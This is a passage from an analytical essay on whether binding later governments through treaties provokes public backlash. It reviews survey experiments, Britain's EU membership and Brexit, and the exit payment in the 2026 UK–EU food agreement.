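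In *Promises or Policies?*, Chaudoin (2012) tried to separate the two. He recruited about 3,500 Americans online and told them that a president had restricted imports of European metal brackets to save jobs at an American firm. Everyone read the argument for the restrictions. Some also read that the restrictions violated free trade agreements and that Europe would sue at the World Trade Organization (WTO). Approval of the president was 68.8% among people who read no argument against the restrictions and 58.0% among those who read about the violation, a drop of 10.8 percentage points. An argument that the restrictions would eliminate construction jobs had almost no effect on approval.

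Chaudoin then divided respondents by their views on trade. The drop was 5.2 points among people who favoured free trade and 6.3 points among those who opposed it, but neither drop was statistically significant. Among people with no opinion, it was 14 points. He concluded that a broken agreement matters mainly to people who do not already care about the policy.

The comparison between groups is weaker evidence than it appears. All three estimates have the same sign, and even the 14-point drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In that group, a vague statement that the restrictions would have "adverse consequences" lowered approval by 7.6 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from the effect of the violation. The results for the whole sample support his conclusion better, because people's views on trade explained about eleven times as much of the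 variation in approval as the argument they had read. In a follow-up experiment, reading about the violation lowered approval by about 10 points in one group, but by only 2.4 points in another that had first answered questions linking trade to job losses.

He also tested why people disapprove. In a second follow-up, with about 500 people, he described the violation as a broken promise, as a cause of European retaliation or as a breach of international law. Each version lowered approval by 10 to 12 points, though the effect of the broken promise fell just short of statistical significance. Voters can disapprove of a violation because they fear retaliation, without accepting that the agreement rightly binds them.

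Chaudoin did not say which government had signed the agreements. Casler, Clark and Zucker (2024), in *Do Pledges Bind?*, tested a case closer to a successor's position. In April 2022 they asked 1,232 American adults to imagine that the United States had pledged in 2025 to cut emissions by 65% within ten years. A "President Smith", elected after the pledge, had adopted policies that would either meet the target or make the country miss it. On a scale from 0 to 1, average approval was about 0.73 for the president who kept to the pledge and 0.28 for the one who did not. The gap was about 0.6 among Democrats and 0.14 among Republicans.

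Most of that gap may reflect the climate policy rather than the pledge. In a later experiment with 2,010 Americans, Casler and colleagues gave everyone the same description of a president who supported renewable energy, and told half of them that the policies made the country much more likely to meet its inherited pledge. That information raised approval by only 0.037, about a twelfth of the earlier gap. The smaller figure is the better guide to how much voters value keeping a commitment in itself, but it may be too low because no participant read that the president had broken a pledge.

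A third experiment also tested the commitment against other considerations, by having 2,013 people choose between imaginary presidential candidates whose features varied at random. A candidate who would miss the Paris target to keep fossil fuels cheap lost about 6 points of support overall and 13 among Democrats, though Republicans slightly preferred that candidate.

These results suggest that many Americans, especially those who like a climate pledge, expect a new president to honour it. But the president had inherited the pledge in both scenarios, so the results cannot show whether voters think an inherited promise binds less than one the president made personally. Casler and colleagues also did not say whether the country could lawfully withdraw.

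### Enforcement and control

Other experiments vary the treaty itself. In *Mass Support for Global Climate Agreements Depends on Institutional Design*, Bechtel and Scheve (2013) surveyed people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. Support was higher for climate agreements that cost less, shared the costs fairly, included more countries and imposed a small sanction on any country that missed its target. These features affected support similarly in all four countries.

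The result on sanctions suggests that voters don't dislike every constraint on their government. But it concerns enforcement among members, and a country that leaves may escape the sanction. Respondents may also have pictured sanctions on other countries that cheat, not on a government they had elected to change the policy. They might feel quite differently about an exit payment, which their own country would owe for doing what its voters had asked.

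If voters see a treaty as an exchange, they should care whether the other parties keep their commitments. The evidence is mixed. *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism* (2022) reports that people are more willing to accept costly climate policies when other countries act too. *Commitment-Failures Are Unlikely to Undermine Public Support for the Paris Agreement* (Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer, 2019) drew on surveys of about 3,000 people each in China and the United States. It found that people care what other countries contribute, but that news of those countries' failures was unlikely to reduce their support. In Casler and colleagues' experiment, a president who broke the pledge was only 0.05 less popular when other large emitters kept theirs.

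Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger (2023), in *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, come close to testing the claim that a firm promise gets more from other countries. In three experiments in ten countries with large emissions, they found that one country's pledge increased public support for ambitious policy elsewhere only if it was unconditional. This fits the case for precommitment, but "unconditional" here means that a government will act whatever other countries do. Such a pledge may still be easy for the next government to drop.

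Voters also care who controls a treaty once it is in force. *Who settles disputes?* reports an experiment in which a representative sample of Germans were less willing to accept the proposed trade agreement between the European Union and the United States if private arbitrators would settle disputes. In *Institutional Design, Information Transmission, and Public Opinion*, Brutger and Li (2022) report American experiments in which Republicans strongly favoured a veto for their own country, while Democrats preferred equal voting rules. Even these findings provide little evidence about entrenchment, because a veto lets a country block new rules that other members want but does not help a new government escape the old ones.

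### Leaving, and what leaders say about it

Four American experiments between 2018 and 2020 tested opinion on leaving international organisations. Before the 2020 election, respondents read that such organisations are useful but sometimes fall short, and 65% preferred to stay in imperfect ones. In two of the experiments, people chose between imaginary presidential candidates, and one of these, with 1,824 respondents, did not state the candidates' party. Across the two, Republicans were about 5 percentage points more likely to choose a candidate who favoured leaving and Democrats were 6 to 10 points less likely, so the effects largely cancelled out over the whole sample.

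The other two experiments varied the reason for leaving. In the first, 862 people read that the United States had tried and failed to improve its position in an economic organisation. Support for leaving was 12% when the text gave no reason and 25% when analysts said that the organisation harmed national security, worsened the effects of globalisation or cost too much.

In the second, 2,826 people read about a candidate who boasted of having left several organisations, including NATO. Adding that these organisations did not advance American interests raised approval of the candidate and the policy by about 0.15 on a four-point scale. But a deliberately weak reason, that the organisations' headquarters needed to move, had nearly as large an effect on most questions, so some respondents may have been reacting to being given any reason at all.

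These experiments measured support for leaving organisations that had no notice periods or exit payments, and no respondent was told that an earlier government had made leaving difficult. The experiments show that promising to leave can win a party some votes and lose it others, but not whether a difficult exit would have made either group of voters angrier.

Opinion can also change because a government leaves an agreement. Sabrina Arias and Lotem Bassan-Nygate describe a study of this in *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?* (Good Authority, 2026). In early January 2025, before Donald Trump's second inauguration, they told different groups of Americans that experts considered US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement likely, unlikely or uncertain. People who expected their country to leave supported the agreement less, and the effect was clearest among Republicans.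 When they contacted some of the same people again after Trump announced the withdrawal, Republican support had fallen by 9.3 points. Other events in those weeks may have contributed to this drop, since it is a change over time rather than an experimental effect.

In a similar experiment in Argentina, news that Argentina might leave the agreement also lowered support for it and for international law more generally. News of the American withdrawal had little effect on Argentines' support for the agreement, which suggests they were responding mainly to their own government.

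Joining an agreement can also raise public support for the policies it calls for. *International Commitments and Domestic Opinion* (Tingley, 2019) reports American experiments in which support for emission controls was much higher when the United States had joined the Paris Agreement than when it had not. But promising too much backfired, because people thought less of ambitious policies that fell short of the target.

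A government that signs a treaty may create some of the public support it later cites, and one that withdraws may create some of the opposition. This complicates the idea that perceived legitimacy acts as a check on governments. It also means that a poll taken after either event is weak evidence of what voters wanted beforehand.

Small changes in how leaders talk about a treaty also have some effect. In *Angry Rhetoric*, Brutger, Clark and Zvobgo told 1,027 Americans that recent presidents had expressed either "concern" and "worries" about the WTO or "fury" and "outrage". The angrier words lowered support for the organisation by 0.12 on a five-point scale, with no clear difference between the parties. Among 126 American policymakers the drop was 0.30, but the sample was too small to establish that policymakers reacted more strongly than the public.

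News coverage can have a similar effect even when politicians play no part. *International Investment Disputes, Media Coverage, and Backlash Against International Law* (Brutger and Strezhnev 2022) examines treaties that let foreign investors sue governments before arbitrators. Newspapers in the United States and Canada gave more attention to cases against their own country than to cases its companies brought against other countries, and reading such stories made people more hostile to the treaties. The study is closer to entrenchment than most of the other work because the stories show a treaty constraining an elected government. But the experiment varied what people read about disputes, not how long the treaty would last or how a government could leave it, so the hostility could come from the arbitration itself.

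### From survey answers to backlash

Respondents in these experiments did not face the consequences of their choices. It is easier to say that a president should honour a pledge, or that the country should leave an organisation, when the answer does not affect one's heating bill. The candidate experiments partly address this by making people trade one policy against others, but respondents are still choosing between invented politicians in a few seconds.

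Some experiments leave out party labels, which isolates the effect of the commitment but makes it look more important than it would be in a campaign. When labels are included, respondents may use a treaty as a clue about which side they are on. An American who dislikes the Paris Agreement could be objecting to its cost, to the Democrats who joined it or to being bound, and researchers cannot tell which from a single question about support.

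The most serious limit of these experiments is probably their short duration. Most measured opinion minutes after people read a few sentences, and the longest follow-up in the American study of Paris came within about two months. Backlash needs leaders, money and usually several elections. A voter might tolerate a long-term treaty when it is signed and turn against it only after a new government repeatedly says it cannot change the policy. It is also possible that no party will ever be willing to act on the anger people express in a survey. Records of actual withdrawals cover a long enough period, but the exit rules in those treaties were not assigned at random.

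### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies varies how hard a commitment is to leave and measures whether voters think it rightly binds them, and there seems to be no published experiment that does. Researchers have studied how governments respond to exit clauses. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) examines whether particular notice periods attract more signatories. It also notes that the drafters of the European Union's exit clause meant it to show that membership was voluntary. They were guessing that a visible way out would reassure sceptical citizens, which an experiment could test.

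Respondents could read about a treaty whose policy, cost and membership were always the same, while the following features varied at random:

| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| Exit rule | Six months' notice; a large exit payment; no exit for fifteen years |
| Government that signed | Led by the respondent's party; led by the opposing party |
| Vote in parliament | Bare majority; two-thirds majority |
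| What the treaty guards against | A loss that later governments could repair; a catastrophe they could not |

Respondents would then read that a party had won an election on a promise to leave the treaty immediately. The survey should ask separately whether they support the treaty, whether they think the new government must respect the exit rule (perceived legitimacy), and whether they would vote for a party that promised to break it (willingness to join a backlash). Researchers should record each person's view of the policy beforehand, so that the exit rule cannot influence it.

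If a fifteen-year lock made only the treaty's opponents reject its authority, they would mainly be objecting to losing. If supporters rejected it too, that would be much better evidence that voters value the freedom to reverse a decision for its own sake. The last row of the table would show whether voters are more willing to give up that freedom when the stakes are catastrophic.

Such a study would need to be larger than most of those above. If it compared only two exit rules, with equal numbers of supporters and opponents and about half of all respondents accepting the treaty's authority, it would need about 3,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-percentage-point difference between a lock's effect on acceptance among opponents and its smaller effect among supporters, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a 5-point difference would require about 12,500 people.

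A laboratory version could use real money instead of an imaginary treaty. Groups would vote on a rule for sharing a fund. Some members would then be replaced, and the new majority would find the rule either easy or expensive to repeal. Over many rounds, researchers could see whether people who inherited a rule that was expensive to repeal complied with it, paid to remove it or tried to wreck the fund. This would measure what people do after losing the same vote more than once, though not how a political party organises against a treaty.

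## Britain and the European Union, 1972 to 2026

Britain belonged to what became the European Union for 47 years, so its membership allows opinion to be studied over a much longer period than the minutes or months covered by most survey experiments. Critics of entrenchment often cite Britain's departure as their best evidence. They argue that governments put policies beyond voters' reach, and that voters eventually rejected the whole arrangement. If they are right, hostility should have grown as the commitments became more binding, and other countries bound in the same way should have reacted similarly.

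### How membership bound later parliaments

Edward Heath's Conservative government signed the treaty of accession in January 1972, and Parliament gave it effect through the European Communities Act. The House of Commons approved the bill in principle by 309 votes to 301. The Act made European law enforceable in British courts without further legislation. It also required the courts to apply every statute, past or future, subject to European law, which departed from the normal British rule that a later statute displaces an earlier one.

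The full effect of the European Communities Act 1972 became clear in the Factortame case. European rules gave each member state a fishing quota, and Spanish companies had registered trawlers in Britain to fish part of Britain's quota. Parliament responded with the Merchant Shipping Act 1988, which restricted the register to vessels with mainly British owners. The companies sued under European law, and the European Court of Justice held that a national court must be able to suspend a statute in such a case. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, barred the government from enforcing the new rules against the companies and gave its reasons in October 1990. Lord Bridge, one of the judges, wrote that Parliament had voluntarily accepted this limit on its sovereignty when it passed the 1972 Act.

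Parliament could still repeal the 1972 Act, as it did in 2018, or perhaps explicitly override it, which no government tried. But in practice Britain could no longer legislate against one part of the treaty while keeping the rest, as Canada did over cannabis. A government that disliked a European rule could accept it, leave the Union, or try to persuade the other members to change it.

Labour returned to office in 1974, renegotiated some of the terms of membership and held Britain's first national referendum in June 1975, in which 67% voted to stay. This gave membership much firmer consent than Heath's majority of eight had, and it would satisfy the two-thirds standard that Rappaport and McGinnis favour for entrenched laws. In holding the vote, the government also took for granted that Britain could leave, 34 years before the European treaties had an exit clause.

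However, the commitment changed after voters had approved it. In its 1975 leaflet, the government assured every household that the British minister in Brussels could veto any new law or tax that was against British interests. In 1986 Margaret Thatcher's government signed the Single European Act, which replaced the veto with majority voting on most laws for the common market. The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 created the European Union and extended its powers, and Parliament ratified both treaties without a referendum. Britain was still rarely outvoted. The political scientists Simon Hix and Sara Hagemann found that it was on the losing side in 2.6% of recorded votes among ministers from 2004 to 2009, and in 12.3% from 2009 to 2015. But when Britain was outvoted, both the government of the day and its successors had to apply the new law.

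### The Lisbon Treaty and the referendum lock

Labour promised in its 2005 manifesto to hold a referendum on a proposed constitution for the European Union. French and Dutch voters rejected the constitution that spring, and governments put most of its contents into the Treaty of Lisbon, which amended the existing treaties instead of replacing them. Gordon Brown's government argued that the promise did not apply to an amending treaty. The Commons voted down a referendum by 311 to 248 in March 2008, and Britain ratified the treaty that July.

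David Cameron, the Conservative leader, gave a "cast-iron guarantee" in 2007 that he would hold a referendum on the Lisbon Treaty. He abandoned it in November 2009, after every member state had ratified the treaty, because a referendum could no longer stop it from taking effect. Entrenchment worked here much as its critics describe. The opposition could object to the treaty but did not reach office in time to block it, and undoing it after ratification would have required the consent of 26 other governments.

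Cameron's coalition government responded with the European Union Act 2011, which required a referendum before Britain could agree to a treaty change that transferred further powers to the EU or give up its veto in certain fields. Supporters called this a "referendum lock". The Act was itself a mild form of entrenchment, since it made further integration harder for a later government, though any parliament could repeal it by a simple majority.

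No referendum took place under the 2011 Act, and the Act did not address the powers that Britain had already transferred. People who objected to those transfers increasingly voted for the UK Independence Party (UKIP), which campaigned to leave and came first in the 2014 European Parliament election with about 27% of the vote. At the 2015 general election it won 12.6% of the vote but only one of the 650 seats in the Commons. Cameron had already promised a referendum on membership in a speech in January 2013, in which he argued that consent for the EU had weakened because governments had repeatedly changed the terms without asking the public. On 23 June 2016, 51.9% of voters chose to leave.

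### Mair and Grimm on missing opposition

The Irish political scientist Peter Mair had described how this could happen in a 2007 article, *Political Opposition and the European Union*. He began with the American theorist Robert Dahl's distinction between opposing a government's policies, the politicians in charge and the political system itself. A healthy democracy provides for the first two kinds of opposition, so most of its critics do not need to oppose the system.

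Mair thought that neither national nor European elections gave voters an effective way to oppose EU policy. Voters can replace their national government, but the new government cannot change European policy alone. In European elections, they choose a parliament but not who governs the EU, and the parties mostly campaign on national issues. Mair therefore expected people who dislike a European policy either to give up or to turn against the EU itself.

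Dieter Grimm, a German constitutional scholar and former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, explains in *The Democratic Costs of Constitutionalisation* (2015) why so much policy was beyond voters' control. He starts from two rulings of the 1960s, in which the European Court of Justice held that the founding treaty applied directly in national courts and took precedence over national law. These rulings gave the treaty the force of a constitution. But a constitution normally sets out institutions, powers, procedures and rights, and leaves policy to elections. The European treaties also contain detailed rules on competition, state subsidies and the movement of goods and workers. In a national system most of these rules would be ordinary legislation, which a parliament could amend by majority, but changing the treaties requires the agreement of every member state.

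When the court interprets such a rule broadly, no legislature can correct the interpretation. In 1979, for example, it considered a German law on the minimum strength of liqueurs, which kept a French blackcurrant liqueur off the market, and ruled that a product lawfully sold in one member state should generally be allowed in the others. The ruling overrode national product rules that nobody had voted to repeal, and the EU's lawmakers could not reverse it because it rested on the treaty.

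Grimm proposes keeping only the constitutional parts in the treaties and turning the rest into ordinary European law. This resembles the distinction Holmes's critics drew between fixing a procedure and fixing an outcome. The proposal would also answer part of Mair's complaint, since European elections would matter more if they could change more of the law. It would have helped a British majority less, because Britain had about an eighth of the EU's population and would still have needed allies.

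Immigration fits both arguments best. Free movement of workers was in the founding treaty, so no British government could cap the number of workers from other member states. Cameron nevertheless promised to bring net migration below 100,000 a year. Official figures published four weeks before the referendum put it at 333,000 for 2015, with 184,000 from the EU. In his February 2016 renegotiation, the other governments had offered temporary limits on benefits for newly arrived workers, but no limit on their numbers.

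British governments had some control over immigration from the EU. When eight central and eastern European countries joined in 2004, existing members could restrict workers from those countries for up to seven years, and most did. Britain, Ireland and Sweden opened their labour markets immediately, and many more people came to Britain than the government's advisers had expected. Much of the immigration that voters later objected to therefore began with a British decision, though the treaties prevented any British government from reversing it once the seven years were over.

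### Why people voted Leave

The largest poll taken on the day seems to support Mair. Lord Ashcroft, a Conservative peer who commissions political polls, surveyed 12,369 people after they had voted. Leave voters chose their main reason from a short list:

| Main reason for voting Leave | Share of Leave voters |
|---|---|
| Decisions about the UK should be taken in the UK | 49% |
| The best chance to regain control over immigration and borders | 33% |
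| Staying meant little or no choice about how the EU expanded its membership or powers | 13% |
| Trade and the economy would do better outside | 6% |

If the answers are taken at face value, 62% objected mainly to who made the decisions. The third answer is particularly close to a complaint about entrenchment, because it concerns future changes that British voters could not stop. But the categories overlap, since someone who wants decisions made in Britain may be thinking of decisions about immigration. The British Election Study, a long-running academic survey, let people answer a similar question in their own words, and Leave voters mentioned immigration more than anything else, often together with control. Some poll respondents may also have found sovereignty a more respectable answer than immigration.

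In 2018, Noah Carl, then at Nuffield College, Oxford, asked Leave voters to rank four reasons for their vote. Control over EU immigration came slightly ahead of keeping the EU out of British law-making. 88% of Leave voters ranked teaching British politicians a lesson last, although some commentators had read the vote as a protest against the political class in general.

Attitudes to immigration also predicted how people voted. In the British Social Attitudes survey, 73% of people who were worried about immigration voted Leave, compared with 36% of those who did not name it as a concern. However, when Sascha Becker, Thiemo Fetzer and Dennis Novy compared 380 local authorities in *Who Voted for Brexit?* (2017), they found that an area's exposure to EU immigration and trade explained relatively little of its result. Education, income, unemployment and a history of manufacturing explained much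 more.

Two studies trace the Leave vote to economic shocks. In *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?* (2019), Fetzer compared people and districts that lost more from the benefit cuts that began after 2010 with those that lost less. Support for UKIP rose after the cuts in the places they hit hardest, and he estimated that Leave's share could have been at least 6 percentage points lower without them. Leave won with 51.9%, so a 2-point difference would have changed the result. In *Global Competition and Brexit* (2018), Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig compared regions by how exposed their industries were to the growth in imports from China between 1990 and 2007. Leave's share was about 2 points higher in a region one standard deviation more exposed than another. A higher Leave vote was not associated with the number of immigrants in a region or the recent increase in that number, except for immigrants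 from countries that had joined the EU since 2004.

These findings count against the claim that entrenchment was to blame. Westminster chose austerity, and voters could have stopped it at the 2015 election, although Labour was also promising to cut the deficit. Trade with China is a mixed case because the EU set the tariffs, but British governments decided how much to help the towns that lost their factories. If Fetzer is right, many people punished the EU for cuts that their own government had made and a different British government could have reversed.

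But the studies cannot rule out entrenchment. They explain why some people or places were more inclined to vote Leave than others, but the European treaties bound everyone in Britain equally. Boston in Lincolnshire, where 76% voted Leave, had no less control over EU law than Brighton, where 69% voted Remain. An influence that is the same everywhere cannot show up in a comparison between districts, however important it is. The treaties may be the reason the ballot question was about leaving the EU, even if austerity decided the result. Only comparisons over time or between countries can test that, and neither provides much support for the critics' view.

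### The exit clause and the members that stayed

Hostility to membership rose and fell as Britain became more tightly bound. The polling company now called Ipsos asked for decades whether people would vote to stay in or get out. In March 1980, before the veto began to disappear and before Factortame, about 65% wanted to get out, less than five years after two-thirds had voted to stay. By June 2015, after Maastricht and Lisbon, only 27% wanted to get out and 61% wanted to stay. The campaign for the June 2016 referendum then changed opinion considerably. Opinion responded to the economy, the parties and the news at least as much as to the treaties.

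The age split in the 2016 referendum is a problem for a generational version of the argument, the kind Jefferson might have made. Nobody under 59 at the time had been old enough to vote in 1975, so younger people had the stronger claim that they had never been asked. Yet in Ashcroft's poll, 73% of voters aged 18 to 24 chose Remain, while 60% of those aged 65 and over, many of whom had voted in 1975, chose Leave. Older Leave voters could reasonably say that they had approved something much smaller, but people who inherited the commitment were not especially keen to end it.

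Voters also had lawful ways to leave. In 1983 Labour promised to withdraw without a referendum, and lost heavily with 28% of the vote, though many other issues contributed to its defeat. The Lisbon Treaty, which Parliament ratified without asking voters, added an explicit exit clause. Under the clause, in force from December 2009, a member leaves two years after giving notice unless it agrees another date. For most of the period between 1983 and 2016, the main obstacle was that no major party proposed leaving. This resembles the closed channel that Mair described, although in this case the British parties closed it themselves.

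The same treaties bound the other 27 members, and all of them stayed. They bound many of those members more tightly than Britain, which kept its own currency and border controls. French voters rejected the European constitution in 2005, and three years later their parliament ratified most of its contents in the Lisbon Treaty. Greek voters rejected their creditors' terms by 61% to 39% in July 2015, and within days their government accepted terms that were at least as strict. Both electorates had more reason than the British to complain that their votes made no difference.

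A defender of Mair could answer that countries may stay in the EU without accepting it. He predicted opposition to the system, and parties hostile to the EU have grown in many member states. Marine Le Pen reached the second round of the French presidential election in 2017 after promising a referendum on membership. She later dropped the idea, as did several similar parties elsewhere after watching Britain negotiate its departure. Leaving is also more frightening for a country that would have to introduce a new currency. The difficulty of leaving may therefore have kept members in without making them content, and a count of departures would miss the resulting backlash.

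Denmark offers limited evidence for a different remedy, exempting a country from parts of a treaty. Its voters narrowly rejected the Maastricht Treaty in 1992. The other governments then gave Denmark exemptions from the single currency, a common defence policy and some other matters, and 57% of voters approved the treaty in a second referendum a year later. The Danes have since voted twice to keep exemptions and once, in 2022, to give one up. They have been able to oppose parts of European policy without opposing membership. But Britain had similar exemptions and left anyway, perhaps because none of them covered the policy that angered its voters most.

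The British case therefore supports the claim that a right to leave can turn a dispute about one treaty rule into a dispute about membership as a whole. Such a right protects later voters from being bound permanently, but it does not let them change a single rule. Once people in Britain were angry about a policy that the treaties fixed, the exit clause gave them no remedy short of leaving the EU. Critics usually make a broader claim, but entrenchment does not reliably produce backlash, and it was probably not the main reason for the anger in 2016.

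Leaving is also hard for a British government to undo, because every EU member would have to agree to Britain's return and could insist on terms without the old exemptions.

### The agreements of November 2026

Labour governments since 2024, first under Keir Starmer and now under Andy Burnham, have tried to rebuild ties with the EU without rejoining. At a summit on 20 November 2026, the two sides announced three draft agreements, which they must still sign and ratify. The first would create a common area for food and agricultural standards, so that most British food could enter the EU without the checks that Brexit introduced. The second would link the British and European markets in permits to emit carbon dioxide. The third would let young people from each side live and work temporarily on the other. The House of Commons Library's *UK–EU summit agreements 2026* (2026) also lists a bill,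 introduced six days later, that would give ministers powers to carry out the food and emissions agreements.

The food agreement has an exit payment, which the British press calls the "Farage penalty" after Nigel Farage, who led UKIP before the referendum and now leads Reform UK, which promises to end the agreement. Either side may end it by giving notice, according to *UK–EU SPS and ETS agreements* (Fella, 2026), written for members of Parliament. A side that does so within the first ten years of implementation must pay the other's costs of restoring the border checks and facilities that the agreement had made unnecessary. A side that leaves because the other is in continuous and serious breach is exempt. If an arbitration tribunal confirms the breach, the side in breach pays.

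It is less clear whether leaving the emissions agreement would cost anything. In January, when the EU's demand became known, Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2026) said the expected guarantee might cover food, emissions and other agreements. A BBC report from the morning the texts were published, summarised in BriefTea's *UK-EU Treaties*, said both treaties had a ten-year clause. But the only cost it mentioned was for rebuilding border facilities, and linking two carbon markets does not involve dismantling any. Fella, writing after publication, mentions the payment only for the food agreement. His account is more reliable, and it fits the purpose of the clause.

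A government that left the emissions agreement would still give up considerable economic benefits. In *UK-EU ETS linking agreement* (2026), the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero expects the link to start in January 2028 and to add up to £3.8 billion a year to the British economy by 2040. The link is also meant to exempt £6.5 billion of exports from the EU's carbon charge on imports. These are the government's estimates for a policy it wants to promote, but if they are even roughly right, industry would press any later government to stay in.

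The agreements also depend on one another. None takes effect until both sides have ratified all three. Ending either the food agreement or the youth scheme automatically ends the other, so a government that objected only to the youth scheme could not drop it and keep easier food exports. Britain faced a similar all-or-nothing choice, on a larger scale, as an EU member.

Mair's argument applies even more directly to a less noticed feature that the negotiators call dynamic alignment, which requires Britain to keep its rules in line with the EU's as they change. The European Commission's *Agreement between the European Union and the United Kingdom* covers pesticides, animal welfare, organic labels and genetically modified organisms, among other matters, but excludes marketing standards for wine and spirits. It also preserves the European Court of Justice's exclusive authority to interpret EU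 law. British officials may comment while a rule is being drafted but will have no vote on it. When Britain was a member, its ministers and elected representatives voted on such rules. Under the agreement, a British voter who dislikes a new pesticide rule will not be able to vote against anyone who made it.

Parliament will also be freer to reject a single EU rule than it was after Factortame, which had made doing so very difficult. If Britain refuses to adopt a new rule, the EU may take "appropriate temporary measures" in response, and the agreement can continue. Whether this reduces the pressure to adopt new rules depends on how severe the EU's measures are.

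### Compensation or deterrence

When reports of the clause first appeared in January, Farage said that no parliament may bind its successor and that he would break the clause. *EU ‘demands Farage clause’ in Brexit reset talks with Starmer* (Cooke) quotes a government source who defended the payment by calling exit provisions "a basic staple of any international trade agreement". Government sources also said that any such clause would apply to both sides. *Right-wingers fume at 'Farage penalty' in UK-EU deal* (Herbert, 2026) reports that shortly before the summit Farage called the clause "wholly illegitimate" and promised to renege if he became prime minister. His deputy, Richard Tice, said that Reform would refuse to pay. Euronews' *Brexit betrayal?* (2026) reports that as the summit opened, Farage accused Burnham of betraying Brexit.

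The Conservatives object to the agreements more than to the payment. Their leader, Kemi Badenoch, says the agreements could weaken British sovereignty, according to IBTimes UK's *Kemi Badenoch Defends Brexit* (2026), and has said she would scrap the food deal. Euronews' *UK-EU food deal carries exit penalty, legal text shows* (2026) reported that by late November both parties had signalled they might unpick Burnham's agreements if they won the election due in 2029. Leaving an agreement under its terms, which is every government's right, is different from refusing to pay what the agreement says a leaver owes.

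Farage's constitutional point is correct, because the next parliament can repeal the British legislation and a new government can give notice to leave. But the clause requires Britain to pay if it leaves, and Britain would still owe that money under international law even after repealing the legislation.

Whether the bill is fair depends on what it is for. The first reason to call it compensation is that the treaty ties its size to actual costs. The earlier draft described in The Irish Times' *EU seeking ‘Farage clause’ in Brexit ‘reset’ agreement with UK* covered infrastructure, equipment, and the initial recruitment and training of staff. EU countries have already paid for such things once. After Britain left, the Netherlands hired more than 900 customs officials and 145 vets for Rotterdam, and France spent at least €200 million on officers and inspection posts at its Channel ports and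 the tunnel. If they close posts in reliance on Britain's promise to follow their food rules, it is reasonable that a British government that breaks the promise early should pay to reopen them. The Spectator Australia puts the European view bluntly, arguing that the volatility of British elections is not Europe's problem.

Estimates of the bill range from millions of pounds to billions, but the higher ones are doubtful. The EU's €5.4 billion Brexit fund, often cited in reports on the clause, also paid for disruption unrelated to food inspections, and most of the customs work will continue under the new agreement because Britain remains outside the customs union. Even a bill of £1 billion would be less than 0.1% of a year's public spending in Britain, which would embarrass a new government but hardly prevent it from leaving the agreement.

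Cooke reports remarks that also suggest another motive. An EU diplomat called the clause "a deterrent for Farage and co" and said that the EU wanted an agreement that would last beyond the next election. Under Rodrik's distinction, binding an opponent is the more suspect kind of commitment. But the effect can differ from the motive, because a payment that only covers the other side's loss deters a government only if it values leaving at less than that loss.

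The amount looks defensible when measured against the EU's loss, but the timing looks less so. In an invented example, closing its border posts saves the EU €40 million a year in running costs, and restoring them would cost €300 million.

| Britain leaves after | EU savings so far | Net loss to the EU from having closed the posts | Exit payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | €40 million | €260 million | €300 million |
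| 5 years | €200 million | €100 million | €300 million |
| 9 years | €360 million | None (€60 million gain) | €300 million |
| 11 years | €440 million | None (€140 million gain) | Nothing |

If the payment covered only what the EU lost by relying on the agreement, it would shrink each year and, in this example, reach zero after seven and a half years. A flat payment that ends after ten years overcompensates the EU for later exits and gives a government in the ninth year a strong reason to wait. The EU could answer that the savings were part of the bargain and that it is entitled to keep them. That is a fair reply, but it justifies the payment by the value of the deal and no longer just by the cost of the border posts.

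Dynamic alignment raises a harder problem. Suppose the EU adopts a rule in 2033 that Britain opposed and could not vote on, and a new government leaves because of it. Britain would still owe the payment, because the EU would not have breached the agreement by changing its rules. The EU would thus be compensated for a departure that its own rule change prompted. The temporary measures offer a milder way to disagree, but a fairer clause would reduce the payment when a government leaves over a major rule adopted after the agreement.

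If the agreement starts in 2028 as planned, the payment would apply for ten years, a period that includes the election due in 2029 and at least one more. That is about twice as long as the single parliamentary term that Hohnerlein uses as a reference point for cooperative treaties. However, he is concerned with treaties a country cannot leave, and Britain could leave this one at any time.

### Whether the clause helps its opponents

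Ian Bond, deputy director of the Centre for European Reform, a think tank that favours close European cooperation, wants the EU to drop the clause. In comments collected in the centre's *Labour losses rattle EU reset* (2026), he predicted that Farage would refuse to pay, so the EU would gain little, and that the clause would give Reform more grounds to attack the government. He argued that the EU should want future British governments to stay aligned because they think alignment serves their own interests. ConservativeHome's *A Farage clause in Starmer's EU deal* (2026) argues from the other side of British politics that the clause would damage long-term relations with Brussels.

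Bond may underrate the consequences of refusing to pay. Peers (2026), in *What happens if a UK government removes benefits from EU citizens*, considers a similar case, a Reform proposal that the party admits would breach the 2020 withdrawal agreement. The EU could take Britain to arbitration, and if Britain ignored the ruling it could face fines and then retaliation. The food agreement has a comparable procedure, under which if one party defies the tribunal, the other may suspend parts of the food and emissions agreements and of the main trade agreement, which keeps most British exports to the EU free of tariffs. A government that refused to pay a few hundred million pounds could put trade worth much more at risk. But the EU would have to be willing to retaliate, which would also hurt its own exporters.

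His argument about domestic politics is stronger. A payment to Brussels is easy to explain and to resent, and the phrase "Farage penalty" helps Farage campaign. It lets Reform present a technical agreement on food inspections as an attempt to overrule the next election, which may well matter to voters who have no opinion about veterinary certificates.

Yet Bond himself has identified the problem the clause is meant to solve. He observed in the Centre for European Reform's *Ten years on from the Brexit referendum* (April 2026) that EU governments may withhold a better deal if they expect Reform to abandon it, and that the economic cost of having no such deal could help Reform win. If EU governments sign because of the exit payment, the deal's economic benefits might lose Reform more votes than the clause gains it. Nobody knows which effect is larger. It would help to know whether the EU would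 have agreed to the food deal without the payment, but the published record does not show this.

Reform had promised to overturn the agreement before anyone outside the negotiations had heard of the clause, and the EU asked for the clause because of that promise. Opposition therefore led to entrenchment, at least at first. The same is likely true of many commitments, because governments and their partners work hardest to protect the ones they expect a rival to attack. Entrenched agreements would then face more hostility than others even if entrenchment had no effect on voters. If Reform wins in 2029 and leaves, critics who blame the exit payment would need to compare the agreement with one that Reform opposed just as strongly but could have left without paying.

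## Trade, investment and other treaties that met resistance

We cannot test directly whether the British food agreement would have met milder opposition without its exit payment, but we can compare other treaties, some of which are much harder to leave than others. If binding later governments causes backlash, the treaties with the strictest exit terms should have met the strongest opposition.

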